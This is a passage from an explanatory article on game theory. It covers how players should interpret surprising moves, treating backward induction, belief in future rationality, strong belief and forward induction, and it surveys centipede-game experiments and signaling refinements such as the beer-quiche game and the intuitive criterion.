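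Ben-Porath's result is consistent with Aumann's. Before the game, the trusting player 2 is certain that player 1 will stop, but she is wrong, so she does not know it in Aumann's sense. After player 1 passes, she is wrong again, because she no longer believes that player 1 is rational, although player 1 is.

Initial common belief allows three of the four ways the game can end, since the bold player 1 may also meet the firm player 2 and get 0. It excludes only the ending in which player 1 passes twice. Ben-Porath showed that, in any game of perfect information without ties, the strategies consistent with initial common belief are those that survive one round of removing weakly dominated strategies and then repeated rounds of removing strictly dominated ones.

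Player 2 can pass only if she had completely ruled out a pass by player 1. Suppose instead that she initially gives probability 1/100 to the bold player 1 and 99/100 to the cautious one. After a pass, Bayes' rule makes her certain that she faces the bold player, so she stops. The case against backward induction here therefore rests on what she believes after an event to which she had given probability zero, and ordinary probability theory does not determine those beliefs.

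The usual arguments for common belief in rationality support initial common belief better than any other assumption in this dispute, because players who replicate each other's reasoning before the game can reach it without deciding how they would explain a surprising move. But initial common belief does not imply backward induction, so deriving backward induction from rationality requires a further premise about how players explain surprising moves.

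### Belief in future rationality

One such premise, from *Belief in the opponents' future rationality* (Perea, 2014), is that at every stage each player believes the opponents will choose rationally from then on, whatever they have done before. Players also believe that the others believe this, and so on without end. If player 1 passes at the first move, player 2 can explain the pass in any way, but she must still expect him to stop at the third move. So she stops, and player 1, who expects this, stops at the first move.

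Common belief in future rationality avoids Reny's impossibility result because it concerns only later moves, so a pass cannot contradict it. Each player can treat whatever point the game has reached as the start of a new game. The premise also applies to games with hidden or simultaneous moves. According to Bonanno, Antonio Penta first extended backward induction to such games with a procedure that removes strategies and beliefs, working from the end of the game to its beginning, and Perea then showed how this procedure relates to common belief in future rationality. Perea also gave a simpler procedure, which removes strategies using only strict dominance.

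The premise is less convincing as an account of what a reasonable person would believe, because it requires player 2 to treat player 1's past moves as irrelevant to his future ones. Stalnaker derived a similar condition by assuming that beliefs about earlier and later play are independent. That assumption makes sense if surprising moves are accidents. Selten's theory of trembles also makes past moves irrelevant to future ones, because it treats each of a player's moves as the choice of a separate agent whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the others.

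Whether player 2 should think of a pass as an accident depends on what else could explain it. Suppose she initially believes there is a 99% chance that player 1 is rational and intends to stop, and a 1% chance that he always passes. If a rational player's hand slips one time in a hundred, the two explanations are about equally likely after a pass. The probability that he passes again is then about 51%, so she should pass. If the hand slips one time in ten, the probability of another pass is only about 18%, and she should stop. Her initial doubt about player 1 is the same in both cases, but her best choice changes because it depends on how likely he is to be someone who always passes compared with how likely he is to have slipped.

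This also gives a rational player 1 a reason to pass on purpose in the first case, and a player 2 who realizes this can be less confident that a pass reveals an unusual player. Working out where this reasoning ends requires assumptions about how much each player knows about the other's doubts. Belief in future rationality settles the question by assuming that each player, whatever has happened so far, expects the other to choose rationally from then on.

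Belief in future rationality is most plausible after a single surprise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as less intuitive in games where departures from backward induction are frequent or systematic. If an opponent cooperates in the first fifty rounds of a hundred-round Prisoners' Dilemma, the premise still requires the player to expect defection in round fifty-one, and in every later round even if the opponent keeps cooperating. A player who learned nothing from those fifty rounds would usually seem less rational than one who learned from them.

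One could instead ask player 2 to explain past moves as well. Becerril-Borja and Perea, in *Common belief in future and restricted past rationality*, add a limited belief that the opponents have also chosen rationally so far. Under strong belief in rationality, player 2 keeps believing that player 1 is rational for as long as his moves allow. This leads to the same outcome in the centipede, because she then takes him for the bold player and stops. Each of these premises is a substantive claim about how people should interpret the same surprising move, and none follows from common belief in rationality at the start.

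### When nobody moves twice

Player 1's pass gives player 2 useful information only because he will move again. Asheim and Brunnschweiler therefore study a version of the centipede in which a third player makes the last move and always gets the same payoff as player 1. The third player does best to stop at the last move. If player 1 passes, player 2 may conclude that he is irrational, but he has no further moves, and she has no reason to doubt the third player's rationality. She would therefore stop, so player 1 stops instead of passing.

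This argument also assumes that player 2 treats the behaviour of different opponents as independent. Asheim and Brunnschweiler combine this assumption with common belief in rationality and with caution, which here means that players do not completely rule out any strategy of their opponents. They show that, in games of perfect information without relevant ties, these assumptions leave only the backward-induction strategies if every player moves just once. If some player moves more than once, other outcomes may survive, as they do in the original centipede. Without independence, the result fails even when each player moves once.

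Independence between people is easier to defend than independence between one person's successive moves, because a person keeps the same character and misunderstandings from one move to the next. But independence between people can still fail. If players 1 and 3 heard the rules from the same confused organizer, a strange move by one is evidence about how the other will play.

In the entry game, neither firm has a second move, and the incumbent knows what it will get from each of its options. An unexpected entry may change its opinion of the entrant, but its payoff is still 1 from sharing the market and −1 from fighting. Subgame perfection can therefore rule out the empty threat without any assumption about surprises. It has much weaker support in the games of repeated bargaining, competition or cooperation to which economists also apply it, because players there observe each other's earlier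 moves and have good reason to learn from them.

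## Experiments with the centipede game

Backward induction predicts that no one will pass at the first move of the centipede game, but in most experiments almost everyone does. People may pass because they cannot solve the game, care about the other player's payoff, expect the other player to pass back, or make a mistake. Experimenters have changed the payoffs, the players and the questions they ask to tell these explanations apart.

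### Stopping and passing in the first experiment

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) ran the first of these experiments in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*. The game has two pots of money. Whoever stops it takes the larger pot and leaves the smaller to the other player. Each pass doubles both pots.

| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at the first move | $0.40 | $0.10 |
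| Player 2 stops at the second move | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Player 1 stops at the third move | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Player 2 stops at the fourth move | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody stops | $6.40 | $1.60 |

Some groups played this four-move game, and others played a six-move game or a version with larger payoffs. According to EconPort, an online resource for experimental economics, player 1 stopped immediately in 7% of the four-move games, 1% of the six-move games and 15% of the games with larger payoffs.

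*Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, reports that most games ended after one or two passes and that players became more likely to stop with each move. But between 10% and 20% of the games with six moves or larger payoffs lasted until the end. Of the 138 students, one stopped at every opportunity and nine never stopped. One student went home with $75, but would have earned $7 by following backward induction.

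The students met a new opponent in each game. Later games tended to end sooner because people who had lost money by passing began to stop earlier, but play did not reach the backward-induction outcome. In a replication, *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015), play moved towards that outcome somewhat faster than in the original experiment.

### How a few altruists can change everyone's play

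McKelvey and Palfrey suggested that players believe there is a small chance that their opponent is an altruist. To see why a small chance is enough, suppose player 2 will pass at the second move with probability *p*. Player 1 gets 40 cents by stopping at the first move. If he passes and plans to stop at the third, he expects 20(1 − *p*) + 160*p* = 20 + 140*p* cents, which is at least 40 if *p* is at least one seventh. The same threshold applies at every move except the last, where passing always costs money.

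Suppose 5% of players are altruists who always pass, and the rest are selfish. A selfish player 2 stops at the fourth move, so player 1 is willing to pass at the third move only if he thinks the chance that he faces an altruist is at least one-seventh. He starts at 5%. But if, out of every 100 player 2s, the 5 altruists and 30 of the 95 selfish players pass at the second move, then 5 of the 35 who pass are altruists, which is exactly one-seventh. Player 1 is then indifferent between passing and stopping at the third move, and he can pass just often enough to make a selfish player 2 indifferent at the second.

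In this equilibrium, player 1 always passes at the first move, because player 2 passes at the second with a probability of 35%. Each later mover passes with a probability of about 14%. Selfish players gain by acting like altruists for a while, so a 5% share of altruists can lead to many more passes than the altruists make themselves. McKelvey and Palfrey's own model, which also allows for mistakes, fitted the data with about this share of altruists.

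### When the total stays the same

Passing may appeal to altruists because it increases the total payoff. Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey removed this motive in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*. The two pots start equal, and each pass moves a quarter of the smaller pot into the larger one. The total never grows and the first split is the fairest, so altruists and selfish players should both stop immediately.

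According to Engineering & Science, more than half of the games still went past the first move, although players then stopped at a rapidly increasing rate and all the games ended early. Altruism therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers turned to quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would reduce their payoff more, and know that others do the same.

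The payoffs show why such mistakes would become rarer. If each pot starts at $1, player 1 gives up at most 25 cents by passing at the first move. If player 2 passes at the second move and player 1 then stops, player 2 gets 56 cents instead of $1.25. The model fitted both the constant-sum games and the original ones, so Palfrey concluded that there was no need to assume altruists. His conclusion is about the simplest model that fits the choices, so there may still be altruists among the players when the pots grow.

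### Grandmasters who stop and grandmasters who pass

Chess players are used to looking ahead, and they know that other chess players are too. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had them play a six-move game at tournaments, with pots that began at $4 and $1 and reached $256 and $64 if nobody stopped. Player 1 stopped immediately in 69% of the games, and all 26 grandmasters who moved first did so.

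*Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020), a tutorial by causal-methods that reproduces the data, gives figures for other chess titles. Of 29 international masters, the rank below grandmaster, 22 ended the game immediately, as did 11 of 15 federation masters. Only 7.5% of students did.

Palacios-Huerta and Volij also had students play against chess players in the laboratory, and found that students stopped immediately about ten times as often against chess players as against other students. Facing a chess player does not make a student better at solving the game, so most of this change must come from what students expect of their opponents, or perhaps from feeling less generous towards them.

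In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) used the same payoffs at two tournaments in the United States and found the opposite. Player 1 stopped immediately in 3.9% of 102 games. None of the 16 grandmasters who moved first did so, and nearly 45% of all games reached the fifth move.

Palacios-Huerta and Volij's players knew they were facing another chess player, while Levitt and colleagues told players only that someone in another room had the same instructions. At a chess tournament, though, most would have guessed that the other person played chess. Levitt and colleagues' players also played two other games against the same opponent, but they did not know this in advance, and only 1.9% of pairs who played the centipede game first stopped immediately.

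Levitt and colleagues suggest that their players were used to cooperating. Tournament players sometimes agree on a draw in advance, or agree to split the prize money 60–40 whoever wins. One grandmaster said the reason for passing was that the opponent was a friend who could be trusted. These habits may explain why the American players passed, but the players in the Spanish tournaments presumably had the same customs and mostly stopped. No known difference between the experiments convincingly explains why all the grandmasters stopped at the first move in the Spanish one and none did in the American one.

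Even in Palacios-Huerta and Volij's data, stopping immediately may not have been the most profitable choice. Eleven international and federation masters passed at the first move. Eight of their opponents stopped at the next move, leaving the masters with $2, and three passed, after which the masters stopped and got $16. The masters averaged $5.82, compared with the $4 they would have got by stopping immediately. Eleven games are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but they provide no evidence that passing was a costly mistake.

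### Testing the ability to solve a game

Levitt and colleagues also gave their players a game that tests backward induction without involving trust or kindness. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever brings it to exactly 100 wins $10. A player who reaches 90 can always win, because the opponent must then move the total to between 91 and 99. The same reasoning makes 80 a winning total, then 70, and so on back to 10, so the second player can always win. If players may add any number from 1 to 10, the winning totals are 89, 78 and so on down to 1, and the first player can always win.

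In 57% of games in the first version, one player took control at the first winning total, 10, and kept it. In the second version, players solved only 13% of games at the first move, and in nearly two-thirds nobody found the solution before the total reached 78. Even people with long practice looking ahead in chess can fail to do so in an unfamiliar game.

Failure to look ahead does not explain the players' choices in the centipede game. Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version of the race to 100. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and all ten passed. Overall, the fifteen stopped at 17% of their opportunities, compared with 31% and 32% for two groups who had shown partial skill. Players who had shown no skill passed about as often as the fifteen. The top group is small, but the results do not support the idea that people would stop if they were better at backward induction.

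Experiments with other games do show that some people fail to look ahead. In 2002, Eric Johnson, Colin Camerer, Sankar Sen and Talia Rymon tracked which payoffs people looked at while bargaining over three rounds. Someone who never looks at the last round's payoffs cannot be reasoning backward from them, whatever their preferences. Levitt and colleagues report that, according to this study, limited reasoning and social preferences both contributed to departures from equilibrium, and that people's improvement with learning suggests some early failures were cognitive.

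### What players believe about each other

Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, asked players directly about their beliefs. The experiment used two three-move games, each played by 60 students in Pittsburgh over 15 rounds. In one, the total payoff could grow from 30 to 70 points, and in the other it was always 50. In both games, a selfish player 1 should pass if he thinks the probability that player 2 will pass is at least one third, and a selfish player 2 should pass if she thinks the probability that player 1 will pass again is at least two thirds. Selfish players with the same beliefs should therefore play both games alike.

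Players passed more often in the game where the total payoff could grow than in the game where it could not, and player 1 more often expected player 2 to pass. In both games, players usually chose what would earn them most given their stated beliefs, at a rate not significantly below 80%, but they did so less often when the total could grow. Wang proposes that some players care about the total payoff. If so, a measure based only on players' own earnings counts some of their choices as irrational even though those choices fit their preferences.

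Player 2 stated her beliefs about player 1's plan and expectations at the start, and again if he passed. Over the rounds of the constant-sum game, she became more likely to be certain at the start that player 1 was rational and believed her to be rational, but there was no such trend in the game where the total could grow. After a pass, player 2 was seldom certain in either game that player 1 had expected her to pass and planned to stop at the third move. Strong belief in rationality requires that certainty, which makes the test strict, since a player who thought it 95% likely that player 1 had this expectation and plan would fail.

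The level-k model gives another explanation for why players expect passes. In the six-move game with doubling pots, suppose a level-0 player passes half the time. That is well above the threshold of one seventh, so a level-1 player passes until the last move, where player 2 stops. A level-2 player 1 expects this and stops at the fifth move, a level-4 player 1 stops at the third, and only a level-6 player 1 stops at the first. Few people show close to six steps of reasoning in other games. Toshiji Kawagoe and Hirokazu Takizawa found that the model predicts individual behavior in centipede games well without assuming any altruists.

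### Asking for the whole plan in advance

Wang asked players to choose in advance what to do at every move, which shows what they would do at moves that play never reaches. But people may choose differently when planning ahead than when responding to an actual pass. In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 192 people in California play six different six-move games in three ways.

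| How players chose | Options in advance | Average move at which the game ended |
|---|---|---|
| Move by move | None | 3.859 |
| Stop or pass at each of their three moves | 8 plans | 3.861 |
| When to stop, if at all | 4 plans | 4.002 |

Choosing at every move in advance made no difference overall, though in one of the six games it led to later stopping. Choosing from the shorter list of four plans made games last slightly longer, a statistically significant difference. Standard theory predicts no difference, since every version has the same equilibrium outcome. A level-k model can explain the longer games. A level-0 player who picks at random stops at the first move half the time when choosing move by move, but only a quarter of the time when choosing among four plans. Players at higher levels expect this, so they also wait longer.

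The model predicted the direction of the effect but not which games would show it most clearly. Hu and colleagues got a better fit by adding mistakes that become rarer as the payoff lost from them grows. This also raised their estimate of the average level of reasoning from 1.25 to about 4. A good fit to centipede data is therefore weak evidence of how many steps people reason, because the estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions about mistakes.

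### Why passing can be the best reply

At the last move, player 2's beliefs about player 1 no longer matter. In Levitt and colleagues' study, a player 2 who reached it could take $128, or pass and get $64 while player 1 got $256. Of the players who faced this choice, 37 percent passed, including both of those who had played the race to 100 perfectly, so an inability to reason is unlikely to explain those two choices. Players who got this far had already passed twice, so they were probably more generous than average, but the premise of selfish payoffs clearly fails for some people.

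Altruistic players make it profitable for selfish players to pass earlier in the game. At the fifth move, player 1 could stop and take $64, or pass for a 37% chance of $256 and a 63% chance of $32, worth about $115 on average. Players who passed at the first move earned $44.85 on average, compared with $4 for stopping. In *Epistemic Experiments*, Healy measured people's beliefs and their preferences over the outcomes, and found that selfish players pass early because they correctly believe that altruistic opponents will pass back.

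So the premise that fails most often in the standard game is the belief that the opponent is a selfish money-maximizer. A player can doubt this without thinking the opponent is irrational. Someone who passes at the last move because they value the larger total is rational in the sense defined earlier, but their payoffs are not the sums of money in the experimenter's table. Such passes do not refute Aumann's theorem, because the players are not playing the game it would apply to and lack common knowledge of each other's payoffs.

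This defence does not work for the constant-sum games, where caring about the total gives nobody a reason to pass. Early passes in these games must come from mistakes or from the hope that the opponent will make one, so here too some players are not rational or do not believe that their opponents are. These failures seem to matter less, because the games end early and, in Wang's version, players became more confident of each other's rationality with experience.

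## Forward induction in outside-option and signaling games

Forward induction, unlike backward induction, treats a surprising move as evidence about what the same player will do next. Both rule out some Nash equilibria, but they depend on different assumptions about what players believe after a surprise.

### Giving up a certain payoff

Suppose player 1 can either stay out, which gives each player a payoff of 2, or enter a coordination game in which both players choose at the same time. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

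| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Entering and then playing B gives player 1 at most 1, so staying out strictly dominates it. If player 2 sees him enter and believes he is rational, she must expect T. She then plays L, which gives her 1, while R would give her 0. Player 1 can work this out, so he enters, plays T and gets 3.

This argument removes a subgame-perfect equilibrium. B and R form a Nash equilibrium of the coordination game, and if both players expect it to follow entry, player 1 does better by staying out and getting 2. This equilibrium survives backward induction, which solves the coordination game without considering earlier moves. But player 2's plan to answer entry with R makes sense only if she expects player 1 to give up 2 to get at most 1.

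### Strong belief in rationality

Common belief in rationality at the start of the game does not rule out this equilibrium. Player 2 may start out certain that player 1 is rational, expects R and will stay out. If he enters, she can conclude that he is irrational, expect him to play B and respond with R.

Entry contradicts player 2's belief that player 1 is rational and expects R. She can either stop believing that he is rational or conclude that he expects L. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2001), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, describe forward induction as a rule for such choices. A player strongly believes a statement if she is certain of it at the start and remains certain at every point of the game that is consistent with it. Entry is consistent with player 1's rationality because he may expect L, so if player 2 strongly believes that he is rational, she has to give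 up her belief that he expects R.

She cannot strongly believe both statements separately, because after entry she would have to be certain of two contradictory things. This makes common strong belief in rationality harder to define than ordinary common belief. Battigalli and Siniscalchi define it through degrees of strategic sophistication. A first-degree player is rational. A second-degree player is rational and strongly believes that the opponent is. A third-degree player also strongly believes that the opponent has reached the second degree, and so on. If the opponent's move rules out some degree, the player assumes the opponent has the highest degree that the move still allows.

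Battigalli and Siniscalchi proved that players who are rational and have common strong belief in rationality choose exactly the extensive-form rationalizable strategies, a concept Pearce introduced in 1984. These strategies are found in rounds. A strategy survives a round if it is optimal, given some belief about the opponent, at every point it allows play to reach. Wherever the opponent's strategies that survived the previous round could have led, that belief must put all its weight on those strategies. In the outside-option game, the first round removes entering and playing B, the second removes R, and the third removes staying out.

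The same assumption gives the backward-induction outcome in every game of perfect information in which no player is indifferent between two outcomes. It avoids Reny's impossibility result because, as Dekel and Siniscalchi point out, it guarantees common belief in rationality only at points that the predicted play reaches.

### When players rule out some beliefs in advance

The theorem holds only if players consider every belief that an opponent might have. If everyone takes for granted that player 1 never expects L, a rational player 1 never enters. If player 1 enters anyway, player 2 cannot explain the move as rational, so strong belief in rationality does not restrict what she believes next. She may expect B and play R, so staying out is consistent with common strong belief in rationality.

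In simultaneous-move games, restricting what players may believe can only reduce the set of strategies that common belief in rationality allows. With strong belief, a restriction can add strategies, because it may remove the rational explanation of player 1's move that player 2 would otherwise have to adopt. Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, worked out what common strong belief in rationality implies under any such restriction. Each prediction is a set of strategies that are optimal for players who expect the others to stay within the set until the others' moves rule this out. In the outside-option game, one set contains entering with T and answering with L, and another contains staying out and answering with R.

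Whether the forward-induction argument applies to real players therefore depends on what they take for granted about each other. Strangers who meet once have little reason to rule out that player 1 expects L. In a community with a long tradition of staying out, player 2 may have a reason to do so, although an entrant might be the first to hope for a change. Battigalli and Siniscalchi warn that their theorem does not support extensive-form rationalizability without qualification, and offer it as a way to judge whether the assumptions suit a particular situation.

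### The same outcome from different plans

Strong belief in rationality can also lead to the backward-induction outcome while contradicting the plans that backward induction prescribes, as in Philip Reny's four-move game.

| Move | Who moves | Payoffs after stopping |
|---|---|---|
| First | Player 1 | 3, 0 |
| Second | Player 2 | 1, 2 |
| Third | Player 1 | 2, 1 |
| Fourth | Player 2 | 0, 3 |
| Nobody stops | – | 4, 0 |

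By backward induction, each player plans to stop at every move. Player 2 would stop at the fourth move, so player 1 would stop at the third, so player 2 would stop at the second, and player 1 therefore stops at the first.

Now suppose player 1 passes at the first move. If he plans to stop at the third, he can get at most 2, which is less than the 3 he just turned down. Passing is therefore rational only if he plans to pass again, hoping that player 2 will make a mistake at the fourth move, which would give him 4. If player 2 strongly believes that he is rational, she expects him to pass again. She therefore passes at the second move and plans to stop at the fourth, which gives her 3 instead of the 2 she would get by stopping at once.

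Player 1 can foresee this. Passing would give him at most 2, so he stops at the first move, as he does under backward induction. But subgame perfection applies to complete plans, and it rules out the plan that strong belief in rationality requires of player 2. Common strong belief in rationality therefore supports the subgame-perfect outcome but not subgame perfection as a refinement.

### Slips and caution

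Player 2 could instead suppose that player 1 entered by accident rather than on purpose. In the outside-option game, let player 1 enter by mistake with probability ε and on purpose with probability δ. If he enters by mistake, he expects R and plays B, his best reply. If he enters on purpose, he hopes for L and plays T. L is optimal for player 2 only if she thinks T is at least three-quarters likely, so δ must be at least three times ε. If δ is 0.02 and ε is 0.01, T has probability two-thirds after entry, and she should play R.

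Refinements based on mistakes do not remove the equilibrium in which player 1 stays out, even in Roger Myerson's version, where players make a mistake much less often if it lowers their payoff more. If player 1 expects R, entering and playing B gives him 1 less than staying out, and entering and playing T gives him 2 less. Entering and playing B is therefore the more likely mistake, and it justifies R.

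As in the centipede game, the better explanation depends on how likely a slip is. A person may press the wrong button, but is unlikely to pay a large entry fee by mistake.

Forward induction also gets harder to apply when players are cautious. *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (De Vito, 2025) models players who never completely rule out any strategy but regard some as infinitely less likely than others. In its version of strong belief, a player regards every strategy that fits a hypothesis as infinitely more likely than all those that do not, until a move refutes the hypothesis. Players can then choose exactly the strategies that survive the repeated removal of weakly dominated strategies.

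Caution can conflict with the search for a rational explanation. Suppose T and L now give player 1 only 2, the same as staying out. Entering is then rational only if he is certain that player 2 will play L. If she strongly believes that he is rational, she must believe after entry that he has this certainty, and so she plays L. But a cautious player is never certain of L, so no player who is both rational and cautious would enter. After seeing entry, player 2 must stop believing either that he is rational or that he is cautious. As De Vito interprets the concept, she continues to believe that he is cautious, so she may expect B and play R.

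### Beer, quiche and the intuitive criterion

In a signaling game, a sender has private information, called the sender's type, and chooses a message. A receiver sees the message but not the type, and responds. An unexpected message may therefore reveal the sender's type.

In-Koo Cho and David Kreps studied such games in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). In their best-known example, the sender is surly with probability 90% and a wimp with probability 10%. He has beer or quiche for breakfast, and the receiver then decides whether to challenge him to a duel. Surly senders prefer beer and wimps prefer quiche. The preferred breakfast is worth 1 to the sender and avoiding a duel is worth 2.

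| Sender's payoff | Beer, no duel | Beer, duel | Quiche, no duel | Quiche, duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Surly** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Wimp** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The receiver gets 1 for fighting a wimp or for leaving a surly sender alone, and 0 otherwise, so he fights if he thinks the sender is more likely to be a wimp than surly.

In one equilibrium, both types drink beer, and the receiver would fight anyone who ate quiche. In another, both types eat quiche, and the receiver would fight anyone who drank beer. In both cases, the receiver learns nothing from the sender's breakfast, so he still thinks the sender is 90% likely to be surly and does not fight. The quiche equilibrium requires him to believe that someone who unexpectedly drinks beer is probably a wimp, which seems absurd. But it is a sequential equilibrium, because nobody drinks beer in it and Bayes' rule does not restrict beliefs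 about events that never happen.

Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion rejects it in three steps.

1. A wimp gets 3 in the quiche equilibrium. By drinking beer he could get at most 2, even if the receiver did not fight, so he has no reason to switch.
2. A surly sender gets 2 and could get 3 by drinking beer. The receiver should therefore conclude that a beer drinker is surly, and not fight him.
3. A surly sender who expects this response switches to beer, so the equilibrium breaks down.

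The beer equilibrium passes the same test. Only a wimp could gain by switching to quiche, so the receiver would believe that a quiche eater is a wimp and fight him. The wimp would then get 1 instead of the 2 he gets by drinking beer.

This argument requires more than strong belief in rationality. A rational wimp would drink beer if he thought that the receiver would fight quiche eaters but not beer drinkers. The first step rules this out only by assuming that the wimp expects the equilibrium response to quiche. Battigalli and Siniscalchi found that an equilibrium satisfies the criterion exactly when it is consistent with the following assumptions: both players begin with the expectations that the equilibrium describes; the receiver strongly believes that the sender is rational, that the sender expects the equilibrium outcome, and that the sender believes the receiver is rational; and the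 sender expects the receiver to reason this way.

Cho and Kreps acknowledged that the intuitive criterion relies heavily on common knowledge of the equilibrium outcome, and that it treats a departure as "a conscious attempt to break that equilibrium". Common belief in rationality does not give players that knowledge. In the beer–quiche game, even common strong belief in rationality allows either type to choose either breakfast. The criterion therefore helps a theorist who already assumes that the players expect a particular equilibrium, but it does not explain why they would expect any equilibrium.

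### When more than one type could gain

The intuitive criterion excludes a type only if that type could not gain from the unexpected message under any reasonable response. Suppose a strong and a weak job applicant each have an equilibrium payoff of 1, and a job is worth 3 to either. Getting an unexpected qualification lowers the strong applicant's payoff by 0.5 and the weak one's by 1.4. If the employer is willing to hire someone with the qualification with probability *q*, the strong applicant gains when *q* is above 0.5 and the weak one when *q* is above 0.8. Both would gain if they were certain to be hired, so the criterion excludes neither.

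Banks and Sobel's *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games* (1987) introduced divine equilibrium, which restricts beliefs in such cases. Whenever the weak applicant would gain from the qualification, the strong one would too, so the employer must not consider weakness more likely after seeing the qualification than before. A stricter test, D1, requires the employer to be certain that the applicant is strong.

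Banks and Sobel showed that divine equilibria always exist in the signaling games they studied, because every equilibrium in a stable set, as Kohlberg and Mertens define it, is divine. This result links divinity to a general theory of equilibrium, though divinity is weaker than stability, which usually leaves fewer equilibria. Its restriction on beliefs is still a judgment about who is more likely to deviate. For example, the strong applicant would gain from getting the qualification under a wider range of responses, but may be less likely to think of getting it.

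### The Stiglitz critique

Joseph Stiglitz objected that, under the Intuitive Criterion, the receiver interprets the unexpected message but fails to reconsider the expected one. Cho and Kreps reported the objection in their paper and admitted that "the Intuitive Criterion is not completely intuitive". *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) illustrates the objection with a simple version of Spence's model of education as a signal.

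A worker's productivity is 1 or 2. Firms cannot observe it, and competition makes them pay a wage equal to the productivity they expect. Education does not make workers more productive, and *m* units of it cost a worker *m* divided by productivity. In one equilibrium, less productive workers get no education and have a wage and payoff of 1, while more productive workers get 1 unit and have a wage of 2 and a payoff of 1.5. If 10% of workers are less productive, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody gets any education and everyone earns 1.9.

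Both types prefer the equilibrium without education, but the intuitive criterion rejects it. Suppose a worker gets 0.15 units of education. Even if the firm pays 2, a less productive worker nets only 1.85, less than the 1.9 from the equilibrium, while a more productive worker nets 1.925. The firm should therefore conclude that the worker is more productive and pay 2, so the more productive workers deviate.

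But if all the more productive workers do so, a firm that sees a worker without education should infer low productivity and pay only 1. The less productive workers would then also get 0.15 units of education, since that leaves them with 1.85 instead of 1. Once both types choose the same education, the firm can pay only 1.9. A more productive worker then ends up with 1.825, which is less than at the start, so the departure that was supposed to break the equilibrium is no longer worthwhile.

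The criterion selects the equilibrium with education no matter how rare the less productive workers are. If there were none, the others would earn 2 without education. But if one worker in a million is less productive, the criterion predicts that the others pay for education and end up with 1.5. D1 has the same weakness.

Stiglitz's objection does not save the quiche equilibrium. If surly senders switch to beer, the receiver should infer that quiche eaters are wimps and fight them. The wimps then switch to beer too, but 90% of beer drinkers are still surly, so the receiver does not fight. Surly senders still get 3 instead of the 2 they got from quiche. The objection works in the labour market because the second group's response there removes the first group's gain.

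### Comparing equilibria and leaving beliefs open

Zeng uses this reasoning to choose between equilibria. One equilibrium is more persuasive than another if some type strictly prefers it and the other types would also end up switching to it once those that prefer it had left. Zeng's example has three types of worker, with productivity 1, 2 and 3 and probabilities of 35%, 20% and 45%.

| Worker's productivity | Payoff if nobody gets education | Payoff if the two higher types get 1.1 units |
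|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.13 |

The middle type prefers the equilibrium without education. But if the highest type leaves it, firms will pay only 1.36 to workers without education, whose productivity is now 1 or 2, so the middle type does better by following and getting 1.85. In the game with two types, the test selects no education if at most half of the workers are less productive. Otherwise, it selects 1 unit of education for the more productive workers. In the beer–quiche game, it favours beer, because wimps would follow surly senders away from quiche, but surly senders would not follow wimps away from beer.

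This answers Stiglitz's objection, but it assumes that the receiver expects senders to get the equilibrium they prefer. Zeng considers this natural because the sender moves first, but it is an assumption about how people coordinate, not a consequence of rationality. In some games, the comparisons also form a cycle.

Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, objects to letting the theorist choose off-path beliefs. Equilibrium strategies are self-enforcing, but a belief about a point that nobody reaches is neither self-enforcing nor a convention. Milchtaich therefore proposes that a planned response be optimal under every belief consistent with the equilibrium, not just one. In the entry game with two hidden routes, the incumbent's plan to share passes this test.

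Without restrictions on beliefs, the beer equilibrium fails Milchtaich's test, because fighting a quiche eater is right if he is a wimp and wrong if he is surly. It passes if beliefs that conflict with the sender's interests are excluded, because then the quiche eater can only be a wimp. Restricting beliefs therefore allows more equilibria to pass the test, although it allows fewer sequential equilibria. When no equilibrium of a game passes, Milchtaich lets the solution leave some responses unspecified, and the specified responses may still be enough to predict the outcome.

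Theorists can also change the game so that no message is completely unexpected. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) mention models in which the receiver sees messages with some noise, and others in which the receiver has to pay to see them. In further models, unexpected messages get their meaning from what players learn through experience.

### Experiments with outside options

In the outside-option game, player 2 needs second-order rationality to play L, and player 1 needs third-order rationality to enter. Many people reached these orders in Kneeland's ring games, but those games do not require anyone to explain a surprising move.

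In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (1993), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues let one player choose between a certain payoff and a coordination game like the one above. The outside option changed how people played the coordination game, but the results gave only limited support to forward induction. The researchers attributed part of the effect to the asymmetry the option creates. When only one player has an outside option, that player's preferred equilibrium may stand out, and both players may choose it without thinking about what the choice to enter the game reveals.

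In an experiment published the same year, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil auctioned the right to play a coordination game. Groups playing without an auction tended to settle on an inefficient equilibrium, while those who had bid for their places coordinated on the best one. Forward induction predicts this because nobody would pay more to play than they expected to earn. But in 1996 Gérard Cachon and Colin Camerer found that coordination also improved when everyone had to pay a fee, even though paying a compulsory fee is no evidence of anyone's plans. They concluded that people expect one another to avoid choices that are certain to lose money, which is a simpler idea than forward induction.

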